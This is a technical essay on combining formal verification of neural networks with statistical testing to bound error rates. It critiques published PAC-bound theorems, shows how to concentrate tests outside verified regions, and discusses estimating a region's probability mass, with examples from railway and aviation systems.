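With 10,000 tests and $\delta=10^{-6}$, Theorem 2 gives a slack of 0.0215, and the Markov term $e^{-tms}$ is about $10^{-8}$. The proof's factor, raised to the power 10,000, is about 100, which gives the intended product of $10^{-6}$. The correct factor raised to the same power is about 10,000, so the proof establishes only that the failure probability is at most about $10^{-4}$.

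That alone doesn't make the theorem false, because Markov's inequality usually overstates a probability. In this example, the bound fails when 4,785 or fewer of the 10,000 tests land outside the region, which is as likely as getting 4,785 or fewer heads from 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. The exact probability is about $9\times10^{-6}$, nine times the limit in Theorem 2, so the theorem is false as stated.

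The discrepancy depends on the confidence level. These are the figures for the same network and 10,000 tests.

| Permitted failure probability | Slack from Theorem 2 | Actual failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.023 |
| 0.001 | 0.0152 | 0.0012 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.0215 | $8.9\times10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.0263 | $7.6\times10^{-8}$ |

If the verified region has a mass of at most one half, no fixed percentage reduction of Hoeffding's slack can hold at every confidence level, so a better proof would not make the theorem hold there. *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) gives, for each error rate, the smallest constant that can replace the $1/4$ in Hoeffding's lemma. When the error rate is one half, that constant is $1/4$, and a verified region of this size doesn't rule out that error rate. If the mass is 0.2, a network that is wrong on 62.5%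 of the inputs outside the region has a true error of 0.5.

### When the figures still hold

For a network that is rarely wrong, the conclusion of Theorem 2 is true even though the proof fails. Kakade, in *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds*, derives an inequality that takes account of a low error rate. For losses between 0 and 1, the test error falls short of the true error by $s$ or more with probability at most

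$$\exp\Big(-\frac{ms^2}{2R}\Big)$$

The failure probability that Theorem 2 allows for a slack of $s$ is at least $\exp(-4ms^2)$. If the true error $R$ is at most $1/8$, Kakade's limit is no larger than this, so the bound holds. A region with a mass $p$ of at least 0.875 guarantees that $R \le 1/8$, because $R$ can't exceed $1-p$. The slack of 0.0281 at a mass of 0.9 is therefore valid.

The theorem's 95% confidence bound is also valid for networks with higher error rates, provided that each output is either right or wrong and the sample is large. By a normal approximation, the bound fails most often for a network that is wrong everywhere outside a region with a mass of about 0.58, where it fails in about 2.4% of samples.

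Theorem 2 still holds partly by luck. The poor choice of $t$ makes the slack larger than the argument requires, and the excess covers the variation that the argument leaves out. Choosing the best $t$ to tighten the bound would remove that excess. For 1,000 tests at 95% confidence and a mass of 0.9, the slack would fall from 0.0281 to about 0.0123. A network that is wrong everywhere outside the region would then exceed its bound in about 9% of samples, when the permitted rate is 5%.

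Better bounds for graded losses use the variance of the loss. Kakade derives one from Bennett's inequality, with a slack of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{3m}$$

for losses between 0 and 1 with variance $V$. Normally nobody knows $V$, but a verified region limits it. If the region has a mass of at least one half, $V$ can't exceed $p(1-p)$. At a mass of 0.9 this gives a slack of 0.0252, which is lower than Theorem 2's figure and doesn't depend on the faulty step. Walker and Lomuscio were right that a large verified region can tighten a bound of this type.

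### Theorem 3 and the confidence level

Theorem 3 uses the same slack as Hoeffding's bound but gives a new probability that the bound fails. If $k$ of the $m$ tests fall outside the verified region, all the errors are among them, and the average loss over those $k$ tests is $(m/k)\hat R$. Walker and Lomuscio substitute this higher average for the test error and apply Hoeffding's bound again. The difference between the two averages, $\frac{m-k}{k}\hat R$, adds to the slack and makes each failure probability $\delta_k$ smaller than $\delta$.

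If the tests find no errors, there is no difference between the averages. Every $\delta_k$ then equals $\delta$, and the sum comes to

$$\delta\sum_{k=1}^{m}\binom{m}{k}p^{m-k}(1-p)^k=\delta\,(1-p^m)$$

For 1,000 tests and a verified region of mass 0.9, $p^m$ is about $10^{-46}$, so the confidence level stays at practically 95%. Lowering the failure probability from 5% to 4.5% would require a mass of 0.9977. With a region that large, the proof alone limits the true error to 0.23%, which makes Hoeffding's limit of 3.87% unnecessary. Theorem 3 therefore adds almost nothing for a network that makes no errors in testing, which is the kind most likely to go into a safety-critical product.

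Even the term $p^m$ appears only because the sum starts at $k=1$, which leaves out the case where all the tests fall inside the region. In that case the test error is zero, and the bound fails if the true error is larger than the slack. The proof doesn't justify leaving this case out.

Theorem 3 looks more useful when the tests do find errors. For 100 tests with an error rate of 5% and $\delta=0.05$, Walker and Lomuscio calculate that the verified region needs a mass of 0.21 to halve the failure probability and 0.34 to cut it by three quarters. They conclude that significant improvements need a region with a mass of around 0.1.

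Two of the paper's other tables contain errors that favour verification. One lists the masses needed to reduce the bound, but its figures are identical to those for reducing the failure probability. By Theorem 3's formula, the mass that halves the failure probability would reduce the slack by only about 11%. The other table says that achieving the same reductions without a proof would take 4,300% more tests to halve the bound and 15,000% more to cut it by three quarters. Hoeffding's slack is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, so the correct increases are 300% and 1,500%.

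A more serious problem is that the proof of Theorem 3 treats the test error, $\hat R$, as a fixed number. A confidence level is a probability over all the samples that a team might draw, so it can't depend on the test error in the one sample the team drew. The proof also compares the average loss outside the region with the true error over all inputs, instead of with the error outside the region, $R_{\text{out}}$.

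The effect can be large, as it is for the network that is wrong everywhere outside a region of mass 0.5. With 100 tests and $\delta=0.05$, the most likely result is 50 errors, for which Theorem 3 gives a failure probability of less than one in a trillion. The bound actually fails whenever 37 or fewer tests land outside the region, which happens in about 0.6% of samples. That rate is within Hoeffding's original guarantee of 5% but far above the probability from Theorem 3.

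### Applying the theorems to a real network

The theorems require a region chosen without reference to the test sample, but the abstract describes verification results "on regions around test points". Suppose a team draws a tiny box around each test input that the network classified correctly and proves each box free of errors. Those inputs all fall inside the verified region by construction, even if the boxes together have almost no probability mass. The binomial probabilities in both proofs then no longer apply.

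Walker's web summary of the work, *Tightening the Verification of PAC Bounds using Formal Verification Results*, describes regions around training points instead. This avoids the problem, because the training data are independent of the test sample. A team could also use a third set of inputs, as long as it fixes the region before looking at the test results.

Walker and Lomuscio did not test their method on a real network. They calculated their tables from the formulas, and they leave how to use verification results in practice to future work. They also suggest using probabilistic certificates, which show that a property holds with high probability over a region when a verifier can't prove it for every input.

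In the web summary, Walker describes the improved bounds as substantially tighter but adds that their practical effect remains to be seen. "Substantially" is hard to reconcile with a reduction of at most 29%. He also hopes that verification researchers will aim for regions that are large in probability rather than in space. This advice is sound even though the proofs fail, because the true error is still $(1-p)R_{\text{out}}$. A team that bounds the outside error directly, using only the tests outside the region, can make full use of $p$ without either theorem.

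## Spending the tests outside the verified region

The identity $R=(1-p)\,R_{\text{out}}$ holds for graded losses as well as right-or-wrong outputs, as long as the loss is zero throughout the verified region. A team that knows $p$ only has to bound $R_{\text{out}}$, which it can do with Hoeffding's inequality or the exact binomial calculation. Except for figures credited to a named paper, the calculations below are original, and they use only those two tools and textbook statistics.

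### A bound from the outside tests

Suppose that $k$ of the $m$ tests fall outside the region. Their inputs are independent draws from the outside part of the operating distribution, and their average loss, $\hat R_{\text{out}}$, estimates the outside error. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to them with $k$ in place of $m$. Multiplying by $1-p$ gives, with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$R\ \le\ (1-p)\left(\hat R_{\text{out}}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2k}}\right)$$

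The guarantee holds for every value of $k$ separately, so it still holds when $k$ varies from one sample to the next. If no test falls outside the verified region, the proof alone still gives $R\le(1-p)C$.

When the verified region has mass $p=0.5$, $m=500$ outside tests give a slack of 0.0274 at 95% confidence with $C=1$. For the same sample, Theorem 2 gives 0.0316, and Hoeffding's bound without a proof gives 0.0387. With a mass of 0.9 and 100 outside tests, the slack falls to 0.0122, compared with 0.0281 for Theorem 2. In general, the slack is about $\sqrt{1-p}$ times Hoeffding's slack for $m/(1-p)$ ordinary tests, and it shrinks to zero as the mass approaches 1.

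Walker and Lomuscio came close to this bound. Their proof of Theorem 3 already uses the average loss of the outside tests but omits the multiplication by $1-p$. Their theorems fail for the network that is wrong on every input outside a region of mass 0.5, but this bound holds for it. The network's error on the outside tests is 1 in every sample, so the bound never falls below the true error of 0.5.

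### Where to run 1,000 tests

For right-or-wrong outputs, the exact binomial bound can replace Hoeffding's. If none of the $k$ outside tests fails, it gives

$$R\le(1-p)\big(1-\delta^{1/k}\big)$$

The table compares three ways of running 1,000 tests, at 95% confidence, when no test fails. For the ordinary sample, it uses the expected value of $k$.

| Test design | Mass 0.5 | Mass 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
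| Ordinary sample, no proof | 0.299% | 0.299% |
| Ordinary sample, with the proof | 0.299% | 0.295% |
| All 1,000 tests outside the region | 0.150% | 0.030% |

Adding a proof to an ordinary failure-free sample barely changes the bound on the overall error rate. If the verified region has a probability mass of 0.5, the 500 tests outside it limit the outside error rate to 0.597%. Half of that is 0.299%, the overall bound the team already had without the proof. The proof only replaces the evidence from the 500 tests inside the region, which had already passed.

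Nearly all the gain comes from moving the tests outside the verified region. When all 1,000 fall outside, the bound is multiplied by $1-p$, and so is the number of failure-free tests needed to show a given bound. Showing that the error rate is below one in a million takes about three million ordinary tests, but only about 300,000 outside a verified region of mass 0.9. At one test per second, this reduces testing time from 35 days to three and a half.

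Each further tenfold reduction in the number of tests requires a proof that covers nine tenths of the remaining unverified mass. To show that the error rate is at most one in a billion with about 3,000 tests, the verified region would need a mass of 0.999999. The bound also depends on an accurate value of $p$. If the real mass is 0.85 and the team believes it is 0.9, the true limit is 50% higher than the one the team reports.

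A cautious team might keep some tests inside the region to check that the proved property guarantees correct outputs. Moving 100 of 1,000 tests inside raises the bound for a mass of 0.5 only slightly, from 0.150% to 0.166%.

### When an ordinary sample is worth reweighting

A team that already has a labelled test set can't redirect those tests, but it can still replace the observed error rate, $\hat R$, with $(1-p)\hat R_{\text{out}}$. This removes the chance variation in how many tests fell outside. The observed error rate has variance $R(1-R)/m$. With about $(1-p)m$ tests outside, the reweighted estimate has variance

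$$(1-p)^2\,\frac{R_{\text{out}}(1-R_{\text{out}})}{(1-p)m}=\frac{R(1-R_{\text{out}})}{m}$$

The ratio of the second variance to the first is therefore

$$\frac{1-R_{\text{out}}}{1-R}$$

When errors are rare even outside the verified region, the ratio is close to 1. For example, it is 0.995 for a verified mass of 0.5 and an error rate of 1% outside the region.

Reweighting helps when the network fails often outside the verified region. Suppose the region has probability mass 0.9 and the network is wrong on half of the remaining inputs, so the true error rate is 5%. Reweighting then reduces the variance of the estimate by 47%. If 1,000 ordinary tests include 50 errors, the exact 95% upper bound on the error rate without the proof is 6.3%. If 100 of those tests fell outside the region and included all 50 errors, the reweighted bound is 5.9%. Running all 1,000 tests outside the region and finding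 500 errors would lower the bound to 5.3%.

Such a network is plausible, though it may be a poor candidate for a safety-critical product. A verifier tends to succeed on easy inputs, where the network's answer is far from changing, and the unverified inputs may contain most of the mistakes. The team should choose between the ordinary and the reweighted bound before seeing the results, because picking the smaller one afterwards weakens the confidence level.

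### Drawing inputs from outside

To obtain tests outside the verified region, a team can sample inputs from the operating distribution, discard any that fall inside the region without labeling them, and label and test the rest. The remaining inputs are still independent. If the region is made of boxes, the team can check whether an input lies inside a box by comparing each of its coordinates with the box's limits.

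The procedure reduces the number of labels a team needs, but not the number of inputs. Showing an error rate of one in a thousand by ordinary testing takes 2,995 labeled inputs. If the verified region has mass 0.9, the team only has to show an error rate of one in a hundred outside it, which takes 299 failure-free tests. But only one input in ten falls outside the region, so the team has to draw about 2,990 inputs to collect those 299. The rest need no labels because the network is already proven correct on them.

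How much this saves depends on whether the main expense is labelling images or collecting them. A car maker with millions of recorded but unlabelled images would save nine tenths of the labelling work. A team that has to fly an aircraft to collect every image would save almost nothing, because it would need as many flights as before.

If the verified region has a simple description in terms of a simulator's settings, the team can generate only cases outside it, in the same proportions as in the operating distribution. This works best with few input variables. When the region is a set of camera images defined pixel by pixel, it is hard to know in advance which settings would produce an image outside it.

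### Stratified sampling and partition testing

This is stratified sampling, a survey method that divides a population into groups of known size, called strata, samples each one separately and weights the results by size. Neyman allocation, a textbook rule, gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of tests by making each stratum's share proportional to its mass times the standard deviation of the loss within it. The loss doesn't vary inside an error-free region, so the rule assigns no tests there.

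Since the 1980s, software testing researchers have argued over whether a related method, partition testing, finds more failures than picking inputs at random. In partition testing, the tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and runs some tests from each, which looks more thorough than random selection.

Suppose class A contains 90% of the inputs, class B contains the other 10%, and the program fails on 0.9% of all inputs. A tester runs 100 tests and wants to see at least one failure.

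| Allocation of 100 tests | All failures in A | All failures in B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 60% |
| 50 in each class | 39% | 99% |
| All in B | 0% | Over 99.9% |

Splitting the tests equally between the classes helps a lot if the failures are in the small class and hurts if they are in the large one. Splitting them in proportion to each class's probability mass is never worse than random sampling, but here it is barely better. The tester's success depends on guessing where the failures are, even if the classes are drawn more carefully.

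If a verifier has proved that class A contains no failures, the case in the first column of the table is impossible, and putting every test in B is the best choice. Without the proof, moving tests from A to B on a hunch would be risky. The old objection to partition testing therefore doesn't apply to the verified region, but it still applies to any division of the inputs outside that region.

### Testing what verification left unproved

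Verifiers for ordinary software, like those for neural networks, often run out of time or memory before finishing. Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim (2015), in *Just Test What You Cannot Verify!*, observe that engineers then usually throw away the partial result and test the whole program. They propose keeping the partial result and testing only the parts of the program that the verifier did not cover.

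The method records which execution paths the verifier has proved safe. It then combines this record with the original program to build a residual program, which stops as soon as an execution enters a part already proved safe. In one example, a program computes either the sign of a number or whether it is even, depending on a flag. If the verifier has finished only the sign branch, the residual program contains the even-or-odd calculation and the check on its result. Standard testing tools can run the residual program like any other program.

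Czech and colleagues prove that the original program is safe exactly when the residual program is safe. The identity $R=(1-p)R_{\text{out}}$ similarly implies that, for $p$ below 1, the true error is zero exactly when the outside error is zero. It also includes the residual part's share of use, $1-p$, which their theorem leaves out. Their two-page summary, *Just test what you cannot verify!* (2016), describes initial experiments in which partial verification followed by testing was faster than complete verification.

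Some verifiers rely on simplifying assumptions, which makes it harder to say what they have proved. *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2016) gives the example of a bank program whose balance should never fall after a deposit. The verifier proves this by assuming that no addition exceeds the largest number the computer can store, but a deposit that takes the balance past that limit would break the rule. An automatic test generator would explore six paths through the deposit routine, plus those through the routines it calls, and only one of them reveals the error.

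Christakis and colleagues write each such assumption into the program as a condition. A test stops early if everything left in the run has a proof whose assumptions hold, and the generator then skips other tests that would end the same way. In the bank example, only the test that finds the error remains. At best, the method made test suites 19.2% smaller and cut testing time by 52.4%, compared with running the same verifier and generator without this guidance. For an error-rate estimate, the same rule would exclude from the verified region any input on which the proof's assumptions fail.

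A failed proof can also supply tests. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) describes how to turn the counterexample from a failed proof into a test that programmers can run to see what went wrong.

These tools are all meant to find bugs, so they choose inputs for the paths they exercise, regardless of how often those paths occur in use. If 1,000 such tests find nothing, that result can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the inputs weren't drawn at random. Estimating the error rate outside the verified region also requires concentrating tests there, but with inputs drawn at random from the distribution seen in use.

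### Classes of inputs for a railway obstacle detector

The paths through a neural network's code are a poor guide to what to test, because the same layers process every input. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) instead derive classes of inputs from the network's mathematics. They apply this to a camera system that looks for obstacles ahead of freight trains with no staff on board. A false alarm only stops the train, so the safety estimate concerns missed obstacles.

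Two images belong to the same class if a chain of straight lines through the space of possible images connects them and the network gives the same answer at every point along the chain. An algorithm finds the classes from the training and validation images and labels each as correct, a false alarm or a miss. The estimated probability of a miss is

$$p_{\text{miss}}\ \approx\ \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{misses}}P(c)\;+\;p_*$$

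where $P(c)$ is the probability that an image falls in class $c$, and $p_*$ is the probability that it falls in a class nobody has found yet. Peleska and colleagues count every image in an undiscovered class as a miss, which errs on the safe side.

They then test in batches, each large enough to contain at least one image from every known class. The spread of the miss rate between batches gives an upper confidence limit through Student's $t$ distribution, a standard tool for small numbers of measurements. No public set of railway obstacle images existed when they wrote, so they illustrate the method with invented figures:

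- There are ten types of obstacle, and at most two appear at once, which makes 55 combinations.
- Each combination has three classes of misses and three of false alarms, 330 classes in all.
- Misses make up 2% of all images, so each class of misses has a probability of about 0.00012.

Covering every class takes 52,617 images on average. This is the coupon collector's problem of working out how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) based an earlier version of the test on it in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*. Since the average would often be too few, Peleska and colleagues use 90,000 images per batch, which was always enough in their simulations. Five batches make 450,000 images and give an estimate of 2.0%, with an upper limit of 2.09% at 99.9% confidence.

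The classes contribute less to this result than they appear to. The batch estimate is the total number of misses divided by the total number of images, which is the same figure that plain random testing would produce. Grouping the images into batches loses precision, because five batch averages are too few to estimate a spread well. An ordinary binomial calculation on the same 450,000 images gives a limit of 2.06%, and about 230,000 images would be enough for 2.09%. The batches in this example also happen to differ by about half as much as independent draws normally would. With a typical spread, the limit would be about 2.15%.

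Peleska and colleagues accept that their method needs more images than random testing. They prefer it because they doubt that a tester who ignores the network's structure can show that the images are independent and representative. That doubt is reasonable for hand-picked images, since two obstacles that look different to a person may be nearly the same to the network. But images drawn at random from the operating distribution are independent whatever the network does with them. If the tester draws from the wrong distribution, covering every class doesn't correct their proportions.

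The search for undiscovered classes is the more useful part. In simulations with one extra class, every batch found the class when its probability was one in 10,000. When its probability was one in 100,000, one batch in five missed it, and the paper takes one in 100,000 as the largest probability that a missed class could have. The exact binomial bound gives a similar answer without simulation and covers any number of rare classes at once. If the list of classes was final before the tests and none of the 450,000 images fell outside it, then all undiscovered classes together have a probability of at most 0.0015%, at 99.9% confidence.

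In the invented example, 96% of the images go to cases that the network gets right. A proof would save the most tests there, but Peleska and colleagues don't divide those cases into classes. If a verified region covered 90% of all images, the misses would make up 20% of the images outside it, and about 19,000 labelled images from outside would give the same 2.09% limit. The classes they compute aren't yet such regions, because the network is guaranteed to give the same answer throughout a class, but that answer may be wrong for some of its images. They have tried the class-finding algorithm only on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits.

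## How much of the operating distribution a verified region covers

The bounds so far require knowing the mass $p$ of the verified region. In practice, a team has to estimate $p$, and the region's volume as a share of the input space is a poor estimate of it.

For the small "clear" or "obstacle" network from the first section, the verified region's share of the volume can differ greatly from its share of the probability mass. If we cut the square from $-2$ to $2$ into 16 unit squares, plain interval arithmetic proves the answer "clear" in the 12 squares where $x_1$ is at most 1, which fill 75% of the volume. These squares hold 75% of the mass if the operating inputs are spread evenly over the square, 99.997% if the inputs follow a normal distribution around the centre with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each direction, and 2.3% if that normal distribution is centred on $(1.5, 0)$ instead.

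An image with randomly chosen pixels looks like television static, and so do nearly all possible images. A proof about static could therefore cover almost the whole volume of the input space without covering any photograph a camera will ever take.

### Estimating the mass from unlabelled inputs

Clopper and Pearson's method gives a lower bound on $p$ as well as an upper bound on an error rate. The team draws $n$ fresh inputs from the operating distribution and counts how many fall in the region, which requires no labels. The lower bound, $p_L$, holds with confidence $1-\alpha$ and is the smallest mass at which the chance of a count that high or higher is at least $\alpha$.

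The bound on the true error now depends on two estimates, and either could be wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the team divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ between them. If $k$ tests outside the region produce no failures, the result is

$$R\ \le\ (1-p_L)\big(1-(\delta-\alpha)^{1/k}\big)$$

Suppose 90,000 of 100,000 unlabelled inputs fall in the region and 1,000 labelled tests outside it show no failure. With $\delta=0.05$ split evenly between the two bounds, the mass outside the region is at most 10.2% and the error rate there is at most 0.368%. The overall error rate is then at most about 0.038%, compared with 0.030% if the team knew that $p$ was exactly 0.9.

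Far fewer unlabelled inputs would do almost as well. The table keeps the even split and the 1,000 outside tests, and assumes that 90% of the unlabelled inputs fall in the region.

| Unlabelled inputs | Upper limit on the mass outside | Bound on the true error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.6% | 0.065% |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 0.044% |
| 10,000 | 10.6% | 0.039% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 0.038% |

An even split is wasteful when unlabelled inputs are plentiful. With 100,000 of them, the team can set $\alpha$ to 0.001 and leave 0.049 for the labelled tests. This raises the limit on the outside mass only to 10.3% and lowers the bound on the true error to 0.031%. The team has to choose the split before seeing the results.

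Walker and Lomuscio describe the same lower bound on $p$ in an appendix and insert it into their own theorem. They give the combined failure probability as $\delta+\alpha(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability of the error bound alone. This is less than $\delta+\alpha$, but the difference is too small to matter.

The team can use one collection of inputs for both purposes. After counting the 10,000 that fell outside the region, it can pick 1,000 of them at random and label those as its outside tests.

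Showing by counting that a region's mass is very close to 1 takes many inputs. If all $n$ inputs fall in the region, the 97.5% upper confidence bound on the mass outside it is about $3.7/n$. Showing a mass of 0.999999, the value needed in the last section for an error rate of one in a billion, would therefore take about 3.7 million inputs.

### Checking that the sample matches the conditions of use

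Counting the inputs that fall in a verified region gives the region's mass under the distribution they came from, which may differ from the operating distribution. EASA asks applicants to show that their data are complete (they span the combinations of conditions in the operational design domain) and representative (they follow its distribution). Completeness is closer to volume than to mass, so a dataset that is complete but not representative can still give the wrong $p$.

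*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for checking whether a dataset is representative. For each parameter of the domain, an engineer chooses a target distribution, preferably from real-world data. The fallbacks, in order, are reference simulations, a physically plausible assumption such as a normal distribution, and expert knowledge or existing standards. The engineer then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the dataset departs from the target. Stefani and colleagues rejected the chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance mentions, as unsuitable for large datasets, where it flags even a trivial mismatch.

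They call a divergence below 0.05 "excellent", but stress that their thresholds are guidance, not regulatory limits. The 0.05 threshold is too lenient for estimating $p$. If 90% of a dataset falls in a verified region and the divergence is just under 0.05, the region's mass under the target distribution could be as low as about 79%. The share outside would then be about 21% instead of 10%, which roughly doubles the bound on the true error.

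The procedure also checks each parameter separately. Stefani and colleagues run a separate check on pairwise combinations but otherwise leave the joint distribution out of scope. Suppose two parameters are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the verified region requires both to be below 0.5. The region covers 25% of the distribution if the parameters are independent, 50% if they are always equal and none of it if they always add up to 1. Each parameter would get a perfect score in all three cases. Counting the complete inputs from real operation that fall in the region avoids this problem, because those inputs reflect the dependence between parameters.

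### Why small balls catch so few images

A proof of local robustness usually covers a ball around a known input. The usual measure of distance is $L_\infty$, the largest difference in any single coordinate, so the ball is a box. If inputs are uniformly distributed on $[0,1]^d$, a box of half-width 0.1 that lies entirely inside this region has probability $0.2^d$.

For five inputs this is about $3\times10^{-4}$, and 3,125 such boxes would cover the whole space. For the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit it is about $10^{-548}$. Verified boxes around all 60,000 MNIST training images would have a combined mass of less than $10^{-543}$.

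Measurements show that real images, though far from uniformly distributed, are not clustered closely enough for small boxes to contain many of them. A new image falls in a box of half-width 0.1 only if every pixel is within a tenth of the brightness range of the same pixel in the image at the box's center. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which is enough to put the image outside the box.

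In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured the distance between every pair of MNIST images of the same digit. For every digit, the smallest distance was well above 0.05, the largest radius used in the 2021 annual competition for neural network verifiers. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that balls of radius 0.2 cover none of the test images. With none of 10,000 fresh images inside, such a region has a probability mass of at most 0.03% at 95% confidence.

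To find out whether a network can be both robust and accurate, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images, the smallest distance was about three to seven times the radius normally used in robustness experiments for three of the datasets, and 36 times for Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs from the ImageNet collection.

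Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) repeated the measurement in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* and also found the nearest training image to each test image. This image often had a different class from the test image. The table combines their figures with the radii that Yang and colleagues list.

| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Test images whose nearest training image is of another class |
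|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 82% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.271 | 79% |

Park and colleagues label the last column as accuracy, but their text discusses high error rates, and only that reading is plausible.

Together, these figures limit how many test images the balls can cover. If the training image nearest to a test image is of another class, then all training images are at least as far from that test image as the distance in the third column. At least 82% of CIFAR-10 test images are therefore more than seven usual radii from any training image. The figures don't give distances for the other 18%, which may be just as far away.

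A stronger verifier wouldn't solve this. Geng and colleagues show a test image of the digit 1 and its closest training image. The network classifies an altered image within 0.2 of that training image as an 8, so no sound verifier could certify a ball of that radius around it. The test image is more than 0.2 away, so a ball large enough to include it couldn't be certified either.

### Regions defined by the network's own neurons

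Geng and colleagues define larger regions by activation patterns. A pattern lists some of the network's neurons and whether each must be active or inactive. The region consists of all inputs that produce the pattern, however much their pixels differ. A team can check whether an input belongs to the region just by running the network and looking at the listed neurons, so estimating $p$ takes little computation.

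The 2022 paper builds a pattern for a digit from the neurons that behaved the same way on at least 99% of that digit's training images. For the digit 1, a verifier proved that the network answers "1" for every possible input that follows the pattern. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) followed it.

The 2024 paper enlarges such regions by removing neurons from the pattern one at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds. On a network with four layers of 256 neurons, this shortened the pattern for the digit 4 from 712 neurons to 506. The share of test images covered rose from 75% to 97%. The region's estimated volume grew by a factor of about a billion, but nearly all the added volume contained no digits.

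This took 712 verifier calls, each limited to five minutes. A faster variant that tries random groups of neurons needed 25 calls and covered 94%. For VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, Geng and colleagues could only estimate patterns, because no current verifier could prove them.

### Calculating the mass and the violations directly

Quantitative verification calculates how often a network violates a property under a specified input distribution, without drawing test inputs from operation. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) formulate it as a counting problem in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*.

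NPAQ translates the network and the property into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the inputs of interest. Counting the solutions exactly is intractable in general, so NPAQ estimates the count. It uses random hash functions to divide the solutions into small buckets of similar size, counts the solutions in one bucket and multiplies by the number of buckets. The estimate is within a chosen factor of the true count at a chosen confidence level. This confidence level reflects the random choice of hash functions, not any sampling of operating inputs.

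Baluta and colleagues applied NPAQ to 84 binarised networks, whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulae within a limit of 24 hours each. Its running time did not depend on the number of solutions. This is an advantage when violations are rare, because ordinary sampling would need about a billion draws to see a violation whose probability is one in a billion.

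However, NPAQ gives every possible input the same weight, so it measures volume. Baluta and colleagues suggest using weighted counting to represent other distributions but leave this to future work.

Branch and bound can use other distributions directly. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) adapts the technique to probabilities, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, develop a faster version for inputs with a normal distribution. Their algorithm works as follows:

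1. Start with one box that contains nearly all the probability, and mark it undecided.
2. Take the undecided box with the highest probability. Run the network on sample points in it to find roughly where safe outputs turn into unsafe ones, and cut the box along that boundary.
3. Try to prove each piece entirely safe or entirely unsafe with a linear relaxation. Pieces that resist both proofs stay undecided.
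4. Repeat until the undecided boxes have less than a chosen total probability.

When the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its range, and a standard formula gives each of these. The boxes overlap only at their edges, so their probabilities can be added. The total for the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound.

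Checking the 16 unit squares above is one round of this with plain intervals. For evenly spread inputs, this shows that the small network outputs "clear" between 75% and 100% of the time. The exact figure is 93.4%, and splitting the four undecided squares further would narrow that range around it.

Li and colleagues tested their method on a rocket-landing controller and on ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each. The method ran up to ten times faster than basic branch and bound. These networks are small, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Li and colleagues also mention a starting box that contains more than 99.999% of the probability, which can still be too small for strict requirements. If it leaves out one input in 100,000, the calculation can't establish a failure rate as low as one in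 a million.

All of this depends on having the right distribution. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) relaxes this requirement by propagating a set of possible distributions through the network, including different kinds of dependence between the inputs, to get sound bounds on the probability that a property holds. The method has not been implemented yet, so nobody knows how wide those bounds would be in practice.

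Quantitative verification is most useful when the distribution has a physical basis, such as measured sensor noise, or when the probabilities are too small to estimate by counting samples. For camera images, nobody can write down the distribution, so it is better to count how many unlabelled images fall in the verified region.

### Keeping the region independent of the sample

The theorems already fail when the verified region consists of tiny boxes around test inputs, and the estimate of $p$ is also wrong if the team computes it from those same inputs. Suppose a network passes its first 1,000 tests, and the team draws a tiny box around each input, then uses the same 1,000 inputs to estimate the region's mass, $p$. All 1,000 fall in the region, so at 97.5% confidence $p$ appears to be at least 99.63%, when it is almost zero.

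The team then runs 1,000 fresh tests outside the region, and these pass too. Multiplying the two limits, 0.368% each, gives a bound of 0.0014%, but the true error rate is more than 70 times as high. Both runs pass with a probability of about 13.5%, so the bound fails at least that often, although its nominal failure rate is 5%.

The team would have seen a warning sign when it drew its inputs. If the region really had a mass of 99.63%, the team would have needed to draw about 270,000 inputs to find 1,000 outside it. In this example, practically every input the team drew would have been outside.

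Geng and colleagues report a less extreme version of the same bias in a breast cancer dataset. For one of the two diagnoses, the verified pattern, which they found using the training cases, left out 0.35% of those cases but 5.63% of the test cases. Estimating $p$ from the training cases would have understated the outside mass by a factor of 16. The true factor is uncertain because the test percentage represents only 4 of 71 cases, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

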